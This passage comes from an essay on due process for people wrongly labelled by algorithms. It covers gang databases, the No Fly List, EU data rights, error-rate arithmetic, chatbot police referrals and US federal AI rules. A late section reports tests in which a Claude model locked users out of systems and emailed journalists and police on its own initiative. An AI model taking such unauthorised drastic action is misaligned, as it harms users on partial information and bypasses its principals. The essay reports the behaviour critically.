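*K.W. v. Armstrong* is an exception because the tool's unreliability was part of the due process violation. Idaho used a statistical formula to set Medicaid budgets for about 4,000 adults with developmental disabilities. When some budgets fell sharply, the state at first refused to explain the formula, calling it a trade secret. According to Richard Eppink, a lawyer for the claimants, the state had thrown out two-thirds of its records because of errors before building the formula. In 2016 a federal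 judge ruled that the tool arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits. He ordered the state to test it regularly and make sure people had suitable help with appeals.

That order dealt with both parts of the second *Mathews* factor, the existing risk of error and the value of another safeguard. Testing can reveal a fault that affects thousands of people, most of whom will never appeal, so an agency that offers only appeals leaves it to disabled people to find its mistakes. Appeals are still needed because they can bring out facts about one person that no test would find.

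In spring 2025 immigration officials ran the names of about 1.3 million foreign students through a federal crime database and got roughly 6,400 matches. They terminated thousands of students' records in the system that tracks student status. Some matches came from minor offences or dismissed charges. Judges in dozens of cases ordered the government to restore students' records, and in late April it announced that it would do so more widely. Many of the rulings relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids arbitrary agency action, rather than on due process. This route can be faster for victims of a careless match, because they can win by showing that the agency broke its own rules, without proving that the Constitution entitled them to a hearing.

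An arrest requires probable cause, a separate constitutional standard that judges in the surveys put at 45 to 50 percent. The Kentucky judge in Alain Vizcay Osorio's case thought that an uncorroborated face match did not meet that standard. At the 4 percent precision implied by the Detroit police chief's figure, a match would need further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 20 to reach even 45 percent.

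## Notice, reasons and appeal in practice

People can use a right to contest a classification only if they learn of the classification, preferably before the penalty starts, and find out which evidence and rule produced it. They also need time and usually some help to prepare an answer, and the person who hears it should not be the one who made the original decision. The penalty should wait until the appeal is decided. If the person wins, every agency that copied the classification has to correct its copy.

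A process can do each of these six things fairly well and still fail most people. If each worked for 80 percent of wrongly classified people, and the failures were unrelated, only about 26 percent would get all six.

### Why few appeals do not mean few errors

The California Department of Justice publishes unusually detailed annual figures on appeals against inclusion in the state's gang database, CalGang. The department took over supervision of the database after the critical audit. Police must now generally notify the people they add, and anyone can ask whether they are listed, ask the police to remove them, and petition a court.

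| Year to 30 September | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records in the database | 24,031 | 19,146 | 13,691 |
| Requests to know whether one is listed | 11 | 20 | 28 |
| Requests for removal | 16 | 15 | 25 |
| Removal requests granted | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Court petitions decided | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Records deleted because they expired | 9,197 | 6,743 | 7,137 |
| Records the department audited | 349 | 670 | 750 |
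| Audited records that failed | 12 | 15 | 15 |

In three years the police granted 9 of 56 requests for removal, and no court decided a petition. The department's auditors checked only 1,769 records and found 42 that had to be removed, more than four times as many as appeals removed from the whole database. The small number of successful appeals therefore does not prove that hardly anyone on the list has a valid complaint.

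In 2024, 2 percent of the audited records failed. At that rate, about 270 of the 13,691 records should have been removed, but appeals removed four. The estimate is rough because the audit sample leaves out older entries. The California Department of Justice says it now audits criteria entered under the rules it adopted in October 2020. A failed audit also usually means missing or inadequate paperwork rather than a proven false positive.

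The number of successful appeals equals the number of errors multiplied by the share of wrongly listed people who learn of the listing, the share of those people who appeal, and the share of their appeals that succeed. If each share were 90 percent, four successful appeals would imply five or six errors. If one in ten wrongly listed people learned of the listing, one in ten of those appealed, and a quarter of the appeals succeeded, four successful appeals would imply 1,600 errors.

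Police in California added 1,600 records in 2024 and withheld notice only five times, to protect an investigation or a child, according to the California Department of Justice. So people probably had reasons for not complaining other than that they didn't know they were listed. Some may never have received their letters, but others may have seen little point in complaining to the police department that listed them, or known that the label was accurate.

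Auditors also catch mistakes that a listed person would be unlikely to raise. In 2024 they found 143 listed gangs that did not meet the state's definition, and police must delete the entries for such a gang and its members. Someone who had truthfully admitted spending time with the group might never think to argue that it was not legally a gang.

The database is shrinking quickly, mostly because old records expire. By September 2025 it was down to 9,948 records. The California Department of Justice attributes 5,650 deletions that year to expiry. Another 20 records failed audits, and police added 1,982.

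### Answering evidence that stays secret

The US No Fly List bars people from flights to, from, within or over the United States. Officials choose the names by applying written criteria to intelligence reports, and need only a reasonable suspicion that someone poses a terrorist threat. Until 2015, travellers denied boarding could complain to a government redress programme, but the reply neither confirmed nor denied that they were listed.

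Thirteen Americans challenged this procedure in *Latif v. Holder* (2014), a case in the federal district court in Oregon. Ayman Latif, a former Marine, was living in Egypt when an airline refused to let him board his flight home. He missed the medical evaluations required for his veteran's disability benefits, and his payments fell from $899 a month to nothing. Judge Anna Brown found that the risk of error was high because officials needed so little evidence and the accused could not tell what to rebut. Appealing to a court did little to help, since the judge would read the same one-sided file. Brown ruled that the procedure violated due process.

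The government then told several of the thirteen that they were not on the list, and it changed the procedure. Listed citizens and permanent residents can now learn their status and the criterion they supposedly meet. They also get an unclassified summary of the evidence if security allows, and they can reply before the head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) makes a final decision.

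Four of the men stayed on the list and sued over the new procedure. Three had received fairly specific allegations, such as weapons training in Somalia, which they disputed. The fourth got a single sentence saying the government was concerned about "the nature and purpose" of a 2010 trip to Yemen. None of the four sent evidence with his reply. They may have had none, but it is also hard to know what evidence would help against a summary.

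Even one sentence can give a person enough to answer. Another traveller, Tarhuni, received a similar one about trips to Libya, replied with a detailed account of what he had done there, and came off the list. Pillard (2026), in *Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration*, mentions his case while rejecting the appeal of Saad bin Khalid, an American whose summary gave him much less to answer. It referred to an association with an unnamed terrorist organisation and to his "candor" in an FBI interview when he was 16 or 17. Khalid suspected that the information came from his estranged mother. If he was right, he might have been able to show that she had a reason to lie, but the government would not disclose its sources, so he could only deny the association.

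### Who decides, and what happens meanwhile

The Threat Screening Center, which compiles the list, also reviews each traveller's reply and advises the TSA on whether to keep the listing. In Khalid's case, the TSA's findings closely followed that advice. The judges accepted this partly because the Center knew more about the subject. The judges also read the secret file, without Khalid or his lawyer. This kind of review can expose a listing that has no evidence to support it, but a false report may look convincing when nobody has had the chance to contradict it.

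Khalid had also challenged his placement on the wider terrorist watchlist, from which officials draw the No Fly List. The D.C. Circuit (2026) held that a district court could not hear that claim because success would automatically have removed him from the No Fly List, which only the appeals court may order.

An airline turned Khalid away in 2019. He received his summary in January 2022 and the TSA's decision that June, and lost in court in April 2026. The ban stayed in force throughout. A slow appeal is dangerous when, as here, the penalty has already begun. MiDAS, by contrast, gave people only 10 or 14 days to respond, which is dangerous when silence leads to a penalty.

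The government has a strong reason not to suspend a flight ban during an appeal, because one missed bomber could kill hundreds of people. But it can allow a single flight while the ban stays in place. It gave Latif a "one-time waiver" to fly home in August 2010, four months after the airline turned him away. If officials could make that flight safe enough, they could presumably do the same for someone who needs to reach a hospital or a funeral before the appeal is over.

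### Cases that end before a ruling

Officials can also end a dispute by removing the person from the list. The Supreme Court's *FBI v. Fikre* (2024) concerned Yonas Fikre, an American who says that FBI agents offered to help get him off the No Fly List if he informed on members of his mosque. He refused, and he alleges that the United Arab Emirates later detained him for 106 days at the FBI's request. He sued in 2013. In 2016 the government took him off the list and argued that the court no longer had anything to decide.

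All nine justices disagreed. The government had promised not to relist Fikre on the information it had, but that promise did not rule out relisting him if he did the same things in future. According to the Supreme Court, two other federal appeals courts had previously treated such promises as enough to end a case. One of them has since revived Saadiq Long's claim, which it had ordered dismissed, as Judge Rushing (2025) explains.

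The *Fikre* ruling let Fikre's lawsuit continue but did not decide whether he had belonged on the list. Two justices stressed that the government need not disclose classified information to show that a case is over. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Fikre v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* reports that in June 2025, twelve years after he first sued, a judge let his due process claims go forward.

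A quiet removal may be an honest correction, and the person can fly again. But nobody has to explain what went wrong, so the same bad source may keep other people on the list. Quiet removals can also make the list look more accurate than it is. Suppose 20 people sue, 10 of them are wrongly listed, and the government removes eight of those 10 before any ruling. Only two of the remaining 12 cases involve a mistake, so judges who decided every case correctly would find an error rate of 17 percent instead of 50 percent.

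### Correcting the copies

In 2004 an official put Rahinah Ibrahim on the No Fly List by mistake. She came off it soon afterwards, but in January 2005 the government revoked her student visa because of "law enforcement interest in her as a potential terrorist". By February 2006 the government had concluded that she had no link to terrorism, yet it kept her on the wider watchlist until September and later put her back on it twice. An official who refused her another visa in 2009 wrote "Terrorist" on the letter by hand. As Judge Brown recounts in *Latif*, nobody discovered the mistake until 2013. A court then ordered the government to purge references to the mistake from all its databases.

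Watchlist entries also go to state and local police through a national crime database. The Fourth Circuit (2025) notes that the version police receive identifies the person but leaves out the intelligence behind the listing.

According to *Escaping the Matrix* (Ffrench and Whitfield, 2024), police in London shared entries from the Gangs Violence Matrix with housing providers, colleges, the benefits department and the Home Office. When people asked whether they were on the matrix, the police would neither confirm nor deny it. More than a year after their son had died, one family received a letter threatening eviction unless he gave up gangs.

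The 2022 legal settlement required the police to tell other bodies about everyone they had removed from the Matrix, and to answer individual requests unless a specific legal exemption applied. When the police scrapped the Matrix in February 2024, they planned to delete its data within three months, but campaigners persuaded them to wait a year. Deleting a false label can also destroy the record of who received a copy, so an agency should trace and correct the copies before it deletes the original.

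### Who can sue over a false match

The Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) limits who can claim damages for a false label that has not yet been shared with anyone else. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, used software to compare consumers' names with a US Treasury list that includes terrorists and drug traffickers. The software checked only first and last names, so if 500 consumers shared a name with one person on the list, at most one of their 500 alerts could be right. Sergio Ramirez discovered his alert in 2011, when a car dealer refused to sell to him and his wife had to buy the car.

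Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that 1,853 of them could sue over TransUnion's failure to use reasonable procedures, because the company had sent misleading reports about them to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because TransUnion had not sent their internal files to any business during the period in question. The majority compared an unsent alert to a defamatory letter that stays in its author's desk drawer. Justice Thomas dissented, joined by three liberal justices. He thought the violation of a person's private legal rights had historically been enough to let them sue.

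Tying compensation to harm that has already happened is reasonable, but it means people cannot use a damages claim to stop a label from harming them. This gap is serious when the label might next go to an immigration agency. The majority left room for court orders against a sufficiently imminent risk of harm. Regulators could cover more of the gap by inspecting name-matching systems before anyone complains.

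### The rights Europe grants

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. An automatic fraud finding like those in Michigan would need to be authorised by a law with suitable safeguards.

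In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed a large loophole that the word "solely" had seemed to leave. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan, and a bank then decides whether to lend. SCHUFA could therefore say that it decided nothing, and the bank could say that its decision was not automated. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. In the case before the court, a poor score nearly always led to a refusal. The same reasoning could apply when one public body scores people by computer and another punishes them, but it doesn't cover an officer who adds up points on a paper form.

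In February 2025, the court ruled on explanations in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she had a right to an understandable account of how the agency had actually used her data, a right Eric Loomis did not have in Wisconsin. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not. If the agency claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

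The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in policing, migration, credit and public benefits. Article 14 requires designs that let people understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias and override the output. For remote biometric identification, such as live facial recognition, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this rule disproportionate can waive it for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, even though a wrong match is most likely to deprive someone of their liberty in those settings.

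Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision that seriously affects them, and of the decision's main elements. It does not entitle them to have the decision reversed, and other laws can restrict the right to an explanation.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and an amendment agreed in 2026 moved the date for these uses to 2 December 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring older systems into line. Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter, so formally it already applies. But that chapter contains the rules defining which systems are high-risk, and people probably cannot rely on Article 86 until those rules take effect.

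People have weaker rights against the police. The GDPR does not cover criminal investigations. A separate directive forbids purely automated decisions with adverse legal effects unless a law allows them and provides at least a right to human intervention. Police can refuse to show someone their file, but that person can then ask the data protection regulator to check it. Immigration authorities usually come under the GDPR, but national laws can restrict those rights too. The AI Act also keeps the register of high-risk police and migration systems non-public. It does not cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so an averaging calculation like Robodebt's would probably fall outside it.

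### What disclosure can give away

Agencies object to publishing their criteria, arguing that people who know the rules can evade them. Suppose 60 percent of gang members and 10 percent of other people display a certain symbol, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6. If police publish the criterion and half of the members who display the symbol drop it, the ratio falls to 3. If half of the other people who display it drop it too, the ratio stays at 6, but the criterion catches half as many members as before.

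This objection is weaker for rules based on events that people cannot undo. The Public Safety Assessment's factors are public, and a defendant who learns that a missed court date raises the score has a good reason to appear in court.

Telling people that they are on a list can also alert them to an investigation, which is a reasonable argument for silence while officials are only watching them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas notes that passengers cannot infer a watchlist entry from extra airport screening, because screening happens for many reasons. But passengers who have been refused boarding already know that something is wrong, so confirming the listing reveals much less.

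The danger to sources is harder to answer. If only three people attended a meeting, describing what someone said there may identify the informant. In *Kashem v. Barr*, the appeal of the four men who had remained on the No Fly List, Judge Fisher (2019) tried to limit secrecy to cases like this. Under the ruling, officials may withhold a reason only if it is classified and truly affects national security, and only if they cannot reduce the unfairness in another way, such as by providing an unclassified summary or showing the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance. They must generally disclose unclassified evidence.

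The men still lost. The court found that the withheld reasons could not be summarized, and that the record did not show whether any of the men had a lawyer with a security clearance. It added that the men already knew most of the reasons, so learning the rest would probably not have changed the result.

A security-cleared lawyer can spot a weak source or a mistranslation but may be unable to ask the client basic questions, such as whom he met in Yemen and why. Britain's special advocates, who are also security-cleared lawyers, have the same difficulty because they generally cannot discuss secret evidence with the person they represent. In a 2009 case about detained terrorism suspects, the European Court of Human Rights held that detainees must know enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions.

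Telling a person the gist of the evidence against them and letting them respond is a sensible minimum for any irreversible sanction. An agency that cannot reveal even the gist can still use the evidence to investigate someone or search their luggage, but it should not use it to send them to a foreign prison, because the one person who might have explained the evidence has had no chance to do so.

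## Rules for more capable AI systems

Most of the tools described so far are crude, such as checklists, averaging rules and short points formulas. Newer AI systems can read case files, photographs and private conversations in bulk, and they keep getting better at it. Greater accuracy does not change the threshold formula, which depends only on how harmful each of the two errors is, but it means more cases can meet the threshold.

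### What better accuracy changes

In the gang screening, a flag had a likelihood ratio of 19, but justifying punishment at a cost ratio of 10 required 990. Suppose a better classifier still catches 95 percent of members but wrongly flags only 0.05 percent of everyone else, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 1,900. It flags 950 members and about 50 other people, so its precision is 95 percent. Punishing everyone it flags causes about 545 units of harm, compared with 1,000 for punishing nobody.

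Such flags give odds of guilt of 19 to 1. If the right ratio were ten to one and the authority could only punish or do nothing, refusing to act on the flags would be a mistake. If the right ratio were 50 to one, the odds would be too low to justify punishment. Even at ten to one, a cheap and accurate hearing would be better than punishing at once, as in the earlier case with the same 95 percent probability of guilt.

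Accurate tools are also easy to use on more people. The original classifier, with a false positive rate of 5 percent, wrongly flagged 4,950 of 99,000 innocent people. A better one, with a rate of 0.1 percent, would wrongly flag 10,000 if applied to 10 million innocent people. An agency that improves its software and widens its search can therefore harm more people than before, while truthfully reporting that its error rate fell by a factor of 50.

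Reviewers may also get worse as the tool improves. When 95 percent of flags are right, a reviewer who upholds every flag without reading the file is right 95 percent of the time, and cannot tell from the daily work that their review has stopped being useful.

### How to show that an error is rare

Suppose a classifier's true error rate is *e*. The chance that *n* independent cases contain no error is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The largest error rate that would still produce a clean run at least 5 percent of the time satisfies

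(1 − *e*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *e*) = −3.0. For small *e*, ln(1 − *e*) is almost exactly −*e*, so *e* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 cases without an error, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is 1 percent. A single error raises the number of cases needed for the same bound by more than half.

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
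|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 474 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |

Somebody must have established the truth in each of these cases. The absence of a complaint doesn't show that a file is clean. At the earlier estimate of four hours for a proper investigation, 30,000 cases would occupy about 66 investigators for a year. The investigators must also be more accurate than the classifier, because if they are wrong in one case in 100, they can't show that the classifier errs in only one in 10,000.

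The kind of case needed to test a classifier depends on the claim being tested. Showing that the false positive rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 people known to be innocent. Showing that precision is above 98 percent takes only about 150 flagged people, all of whom turn out to belong in the category. The precision test is much easier to run and closer to what matters when a flag leads to a penalty. An agency that says it lacks the resources to verify 150 flags should not impose irreversible sanctions on thousands of people.

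A run without errors also provides weaker evidence about small groups than about the whole population. If a minority makes up 2 percent of the 30,000 cases, it has only 600 cases, and the bound on its error rate is 0.5 percent, fifty times the overall bound. The count has to start again if the developer replaces the model or the agency uses it on a different population.

### Overconfidence in language models

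Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can output an estimate of how likely an answer is to be correct. An agency could compare that estimate with its threshold for punishment, but only if the model's estimates are calibrated at the high probabilities where the agency would punish.

A low average calibration error can hide overconfidence in the cases where a model is most certain. Suppose a model assigns 9,000 cases a probability of 50 percent and is right in half of them, then assigns another 1,000 cases 99 percent and is right in 900. Its average calibration error is under 1 percentage point, but it is wrong about 100 people in the high-confidence group, where a 99 percent probability implies only 10 errors.

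*Humanity's Last Exam*, a 2025 benchmark by Phan and colleagues, asked models to give a confidence figure with each answer to about 2,500 expert-level questions. The models of early 2025 got most answers wrong but were usually confident in them, with calibration errors above 70 percent. These errors overstate how overconfident the models were in general, because the benchmark was built from questions that models of the time had failed, and even a well-calibrated model looks overconfident on questions chosen because it got them wrong. Later models also answer far more of the questions correctly. The result is still a reason not to rely on a model's stated confidence in a kind of case where nobody has checked it.

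Kalai, Nachum and colleagues offer an explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses outscores one that admits doubt. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for each mistake. Answering then pays only when

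*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*) > 0

which simplifies to *p* > *t*. This is the threshold formula again, with the deduction as the cost ratio. A threshold of 90 percent means losing nine points for each wrong answer. Developers could test a model meant for benefit fraud or immigration in this way, with a deduction set by how bad a wrongful finding would be. A model that declined to answer would be sending the case to an investigator.

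### When one model screens, reviews and hears the appeal

Agencies may also be tempted to let AI systems check each other. If the same model flags people, reviews the flags and decides appeals, it may repeat its own mistakes, as human reviewers might if they all read the same misleading file. A wrongly flagged person would then have formally received a review and an appeal, but neither would have been an independent check on the original flag.

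Using another company's model for the review or the appeal may help less than it seems. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong options. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models grading other models' answers give higher scores to models that resemble them.

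Both papers used standard test questions or tasks such as screening job applications, not deportation files, so the size of the effect in real appeals is unknown. An agency could measure it by giving the appeal system some of the screening model's known mistakes and counting how many it reverses. As with human review, adding new evidence would probably help more than changing the reviewer.

A careless judge makes mistakes in one courtroom, and the accused may draw a better judge next time. But if every agency uses the same model, a person whose file causes an error at one agency may be misjudged at all of them.

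### AI in US visa revocations

In March 2025 senior State Department officials described "Catch and Revoke", a programme that was to include AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' social media accounts, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). The aim was to cancel the visas of people who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the department said that August that all 55 million visa holders were subject to "continuous vetting" of their social media, criminal records and immigration records.

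The department reported more than 100,000 visa revocations by January 2026, more than 175,000 by August and, according to EconoTimes' *State Department Says Visa Revocations Since Trump's Return Top 300,000* (2026), more than 300,000 by 20 October. These totals do not measure AI's role. According to Greene (2026), *The Trump Administration Has Revoked More Than 175,000 Visas*, the department attributes most revocations to criminal activity. Other revocations are based on a legal category and need no prediction about the person. For example, AP's *US set for largest mass visa revocation in history* (2026) describes a plan to revoke up to 200,000 business and tourist visas held by people who had sought asylum.

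AIP's *Developments following reactivations* reports that about 8,000 of the visas revoked in 2025 belonged to students. It adds that nobody outside the government knows whether new revocations still come from simple matches with the federal crime database, the method behind the mass termination of student records that spring.

The best-documented screening of students relied on people. In *Stanford Daily v. Rubio* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes a team of analysts who were told to go through about 5,000 names, most of them from Canary Mission, a website that lists people it accuses of hatred of the United States, Israel or Jews. The team wrote reports on fewer than 5 percent of the names. The senior official in charge received no definition of "supporting terrorist organisations", and the official who recommended action to the Secretary of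 State never received guidance on what counted as antisemitism.

A language model could have read those 5,000 profiles in an afternoon, and probably more consistently than the analysts did. But if no one has defined the category, the classifier's answers can't be right or wrong, and its false positive rate can't be measured. The court also held that the visa and deportation provisions were unconstitutional as applied to protected speech, so even a tool that identified pro-Palestinian opinions with perfect accuracy would have selected people whom the government had no right to punish for those opinions.

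Even when the category is legitimate, most of a model's flags can be wrong. Suppose one visa holder in 10,000 is a real security threat, and a model catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of everyone else. Among 55 million people, it would find 4,950 threats and wrongly flag about 55,000 others, so its precision would be 8 percent. To reach the 91 percent threshold, it could wrongly flag only 495 people, or nine in every million. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is this low would take more than 300,000 test cases of people who are not threats, with none wrongly flagged. Officials can use flags from a screening this wide to decide whose file to open, but a flag alone cannot justify a revocation.

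Past visa decisions are poor evidence of a classifier's accuracy. *Are AI Consular Officers Our Future*, published by the American diplomats' association AFSA, notes that the State Department keeps millions of old applications that software could sort by nationality, profession and age. But nobody knows how the refused applicants would have behaved, and bail data has the same gap.

### Account bans and referrals to the police

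AI companies also run classifiers on their own users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process for ChatGPT. Automated systems, including machine-learning classifiers and language models, flag conversations that may involve violence. Trained staff then read each flagged conversation in context and can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case. Users can appeal a ban. If staff find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company tells the police.

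A ban usually does limited harm, so a fairly low threshold is reasonable, but a police referral can lead to jail. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but did not state which countries they went to, how many led to arrests or how the total compared with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to publishing those figures.

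OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists a far larger number, 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual exploitation in the first half of 2026. US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material, and software can recognise known images by comparing digital fingerprints. But OpenAI sets its own threshold for reporting threats of violence, and it has to judge what the user meant.

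### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The attacker first killed their mother and half-brother, then five children and an educator at the local secondary school. The attack wounded 27 others, according to the BC Government (2026).

OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers had then considered whether to tell the police. They decided against it because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The classifier and the first part of the review therefore worked, and the false negative arose at the threshold for referral.

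The ban may have given false comfort, because the attacker had a second account that OpenAI found only after the police had released the attacker's name. A ban also ends a conversation that might have supplied clearer evidence, so the company loses some of its chance to decide later on better evidence unless it can recognise the user if they return.

O'Leary wrote in a letter that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible "several months ago", because someone planning violence may never mention a target, a weapon and a date to a chatbot. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that OpenAI did not answer when asked exactly when the change took effect. Read literally, the letter puts it before the shooting. If so, reviewing the users banned under the old criteria might have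 alerted police to this one in time. The letter does not mention such a review. An institution that lowers a threshold because it was missing dangerous people ought to review recent cases that fell just short of the old one.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Lawsuits allege that staff recommended alerting the police and that the company's global affairs team overruled them, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Jeong (2026), a South Korean lawyer writing for iNews24, counts 37 suits by victims and members of the school community, plus one by the province, and notes that no one has yet proved who made the decision, how specific the conversations were or whether a referral would have prevented the attack.

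Even with that uncertainty, this is the best case for a low threshold. Suppose a wrongful referral counts as 1 unit of harm, a missed mass shooting counts as 1,000, and a tip enables the police to stop one attack in five. Failing to refer a future killer then does 200 units of expected harm, so it would make sense to refer anyone whose chance of being one is above 1/201, or about 0.5 percent.

Whether a company should refer flagged users to the police depends heavily on what the police do with the tip. Suppose a system monitors 500 million users, one in a million of whom is planning an attack. It catches 90 percent of the attackers and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users. It then identifies 450 attackers and about 50,000 harmless people, a precision of 0.9 percent. If a wrongful referral means a short conversation with an officer, that precision is high enough to justify referrals.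 If a wrongful referral sometimes means weeks in a cell, raising its average harm from 1 to 5, the required precision rises to 2.4 percent and the company should not refer anyone without further review. Many referrals would also overwhelm the police, and people with violent thoughts might stop telling anyone about them.

### What happened after two referrals

In one case, OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old in Florida who had told its chatbot of plans to rape and kill his former girlfriend. IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology site citing USA Today, reports that officers visited the woman, who had screenshots of his threats and harassment. They arrested him in May 2026, and in August he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation. The tip worked as a lead should, because it led police to evidence that did not depend on the chatbot.

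In the other case, a Brazilian farmer had told ChatGPT that he wanted to kill his eight-year-old son. Police believed he meant to act by 20 June and arrested him on 19 June, three days after Brazil's justice ministry had passed on the information. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a rope tied in a noose in his home, according to a BBC report carried by InternetUA (2026). A police chief said everything the platform had reported was confirmed. The man denies any intention to harm his son, and his lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. He spent 54 days in custody and had not been charged when he was released with an electronic tag.

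He may have been about to commit a murder. But a noose is better evidence of a suicide risk than of a plan to kill a child, and the bottles prove little until a laboratory has tested them. Holding him for a few days while the police made those checks is easy to defend, but fifty-four days is harder to defend because a court could have kept him away from the boy with the tag and no-contact order it eventually used.

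In both cases the police received only the user's side of the conversation. The Brazilian's lawyer objects to this, according to Rijo, and the objection is reasonable. The chatbot's replies might show that it had proposed a piece of fiction or encouraged the user. A company that refers someone to the police should preserve the whole conversation and make it available to the defence.

British Columbia's premier, David Eby, argues that companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", and wants one national standard. Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures* (2026) reports that federal ministers threatened to legislate if OpenAI did not act quickly. A legal standard would at least settle the dilemma Jeong describes, in which a company risks a negligence claim if it doesn't report a user and a privacy claim if it does. The standard would also need to cover wrongful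 reports. Companies face lawsuits and public anger when they miss a killer, but a wrongly reported user may never learn why the police came, so a company that sets its own threshold has growing reasons to report too many people.

### Models that contact the authorities themselves

In these cases a person decided to call the police. An AI system with access to email could contact them by itself. Anthropic reported such behaviour in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. When testers gave the model a command line, evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users and an instruction such as "take initiative", it frequently took drastic steps, including locking users out of systems and emailing journalists and law enforcement. Anthropic warned that this could misfire if users gave the model incomplete or misleading information.

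There is a serious risk that a model will mistake innocent conduct for misconduct, because it often sees only the documents someone has chosen to show it and cannot ask a colleague whether an odd payment has an innocent explanation. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should basically rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, at least for now. The stated reasons are that Claude's judgement is not yet good enough, that mistakes could be harmful and that society has no arrangements for handling such reports.

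Anthropic's staff can still make a report. In a blog post titled *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) counts two such referrals in six weeks, one over an alleged threat against Anthropic's chief executive. Brinsa objects that the company has published no threshold for them. Keeping a person in charge of the decision is sensible for now, because a model that wrongly contacted the police in one conversation out of 100,000 would make 10,000 false reports in a billion conversations.

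### The US federal minimum

The main American rules on the government's own use of AI are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning a system whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency that uses one must do the following:

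- test it before deployment, in conditions like those of its real use
- write an impact assessment
- monitor its performance and any harm it does
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and a way to intervene
- give affected people a route to human review or appeal
- consult its users and the public.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the system. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for example if it would seriously impede critical operations. The memo does not apply to national security systems.

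These are reasonable practices, but the memo sets no maximum error rate and does not make the requirements stricter as the harm becomes harder to undo. An agency could test a system, find that a third of its flags were wrong, record this in the impact assessment and keep using the system. The phrase "principal basis" is also open to interpretation. Officials who revoke a visa after an AI system flags the person's posts can say that their own reading of the posts was the basis. Because the memo covers only AI, it would not have applied to the paper form officials used to send men to El Salvador.

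### An illustrative scale

The table below fills in what the memo leaves out. It is illustrative and based on the arithmetic in earlier sections. No government has adopted it.

| Harm to a wrongly classified person | Cost ratio | Probability required | Review | Delay | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second look at their file | 0.1 | 9% | The second look itself | None | Needed only if the label is stored or shared |
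| A short payment hold or an account ban | 1 | 50% | Sample checks, with planted errors | None | Prompt, to a person who can restore everything |
| A large debt, months in jail or ordinary deportation | 10 | 91% | Someone looks for evidence outside the file | Until a hearing | Before the penalty, with the evidence disclosed |
| Removal to persecution or to prison without a fixed end | 50 | 98% | A judge, with evidence independent of the classifier | Until the appeal ends | In court, with a lawyer |
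| Death | 1,000 | 99.9% | As above, with a duty to keep investigating | Until every appeal ends | In court, reopened whenever new evidence appears |

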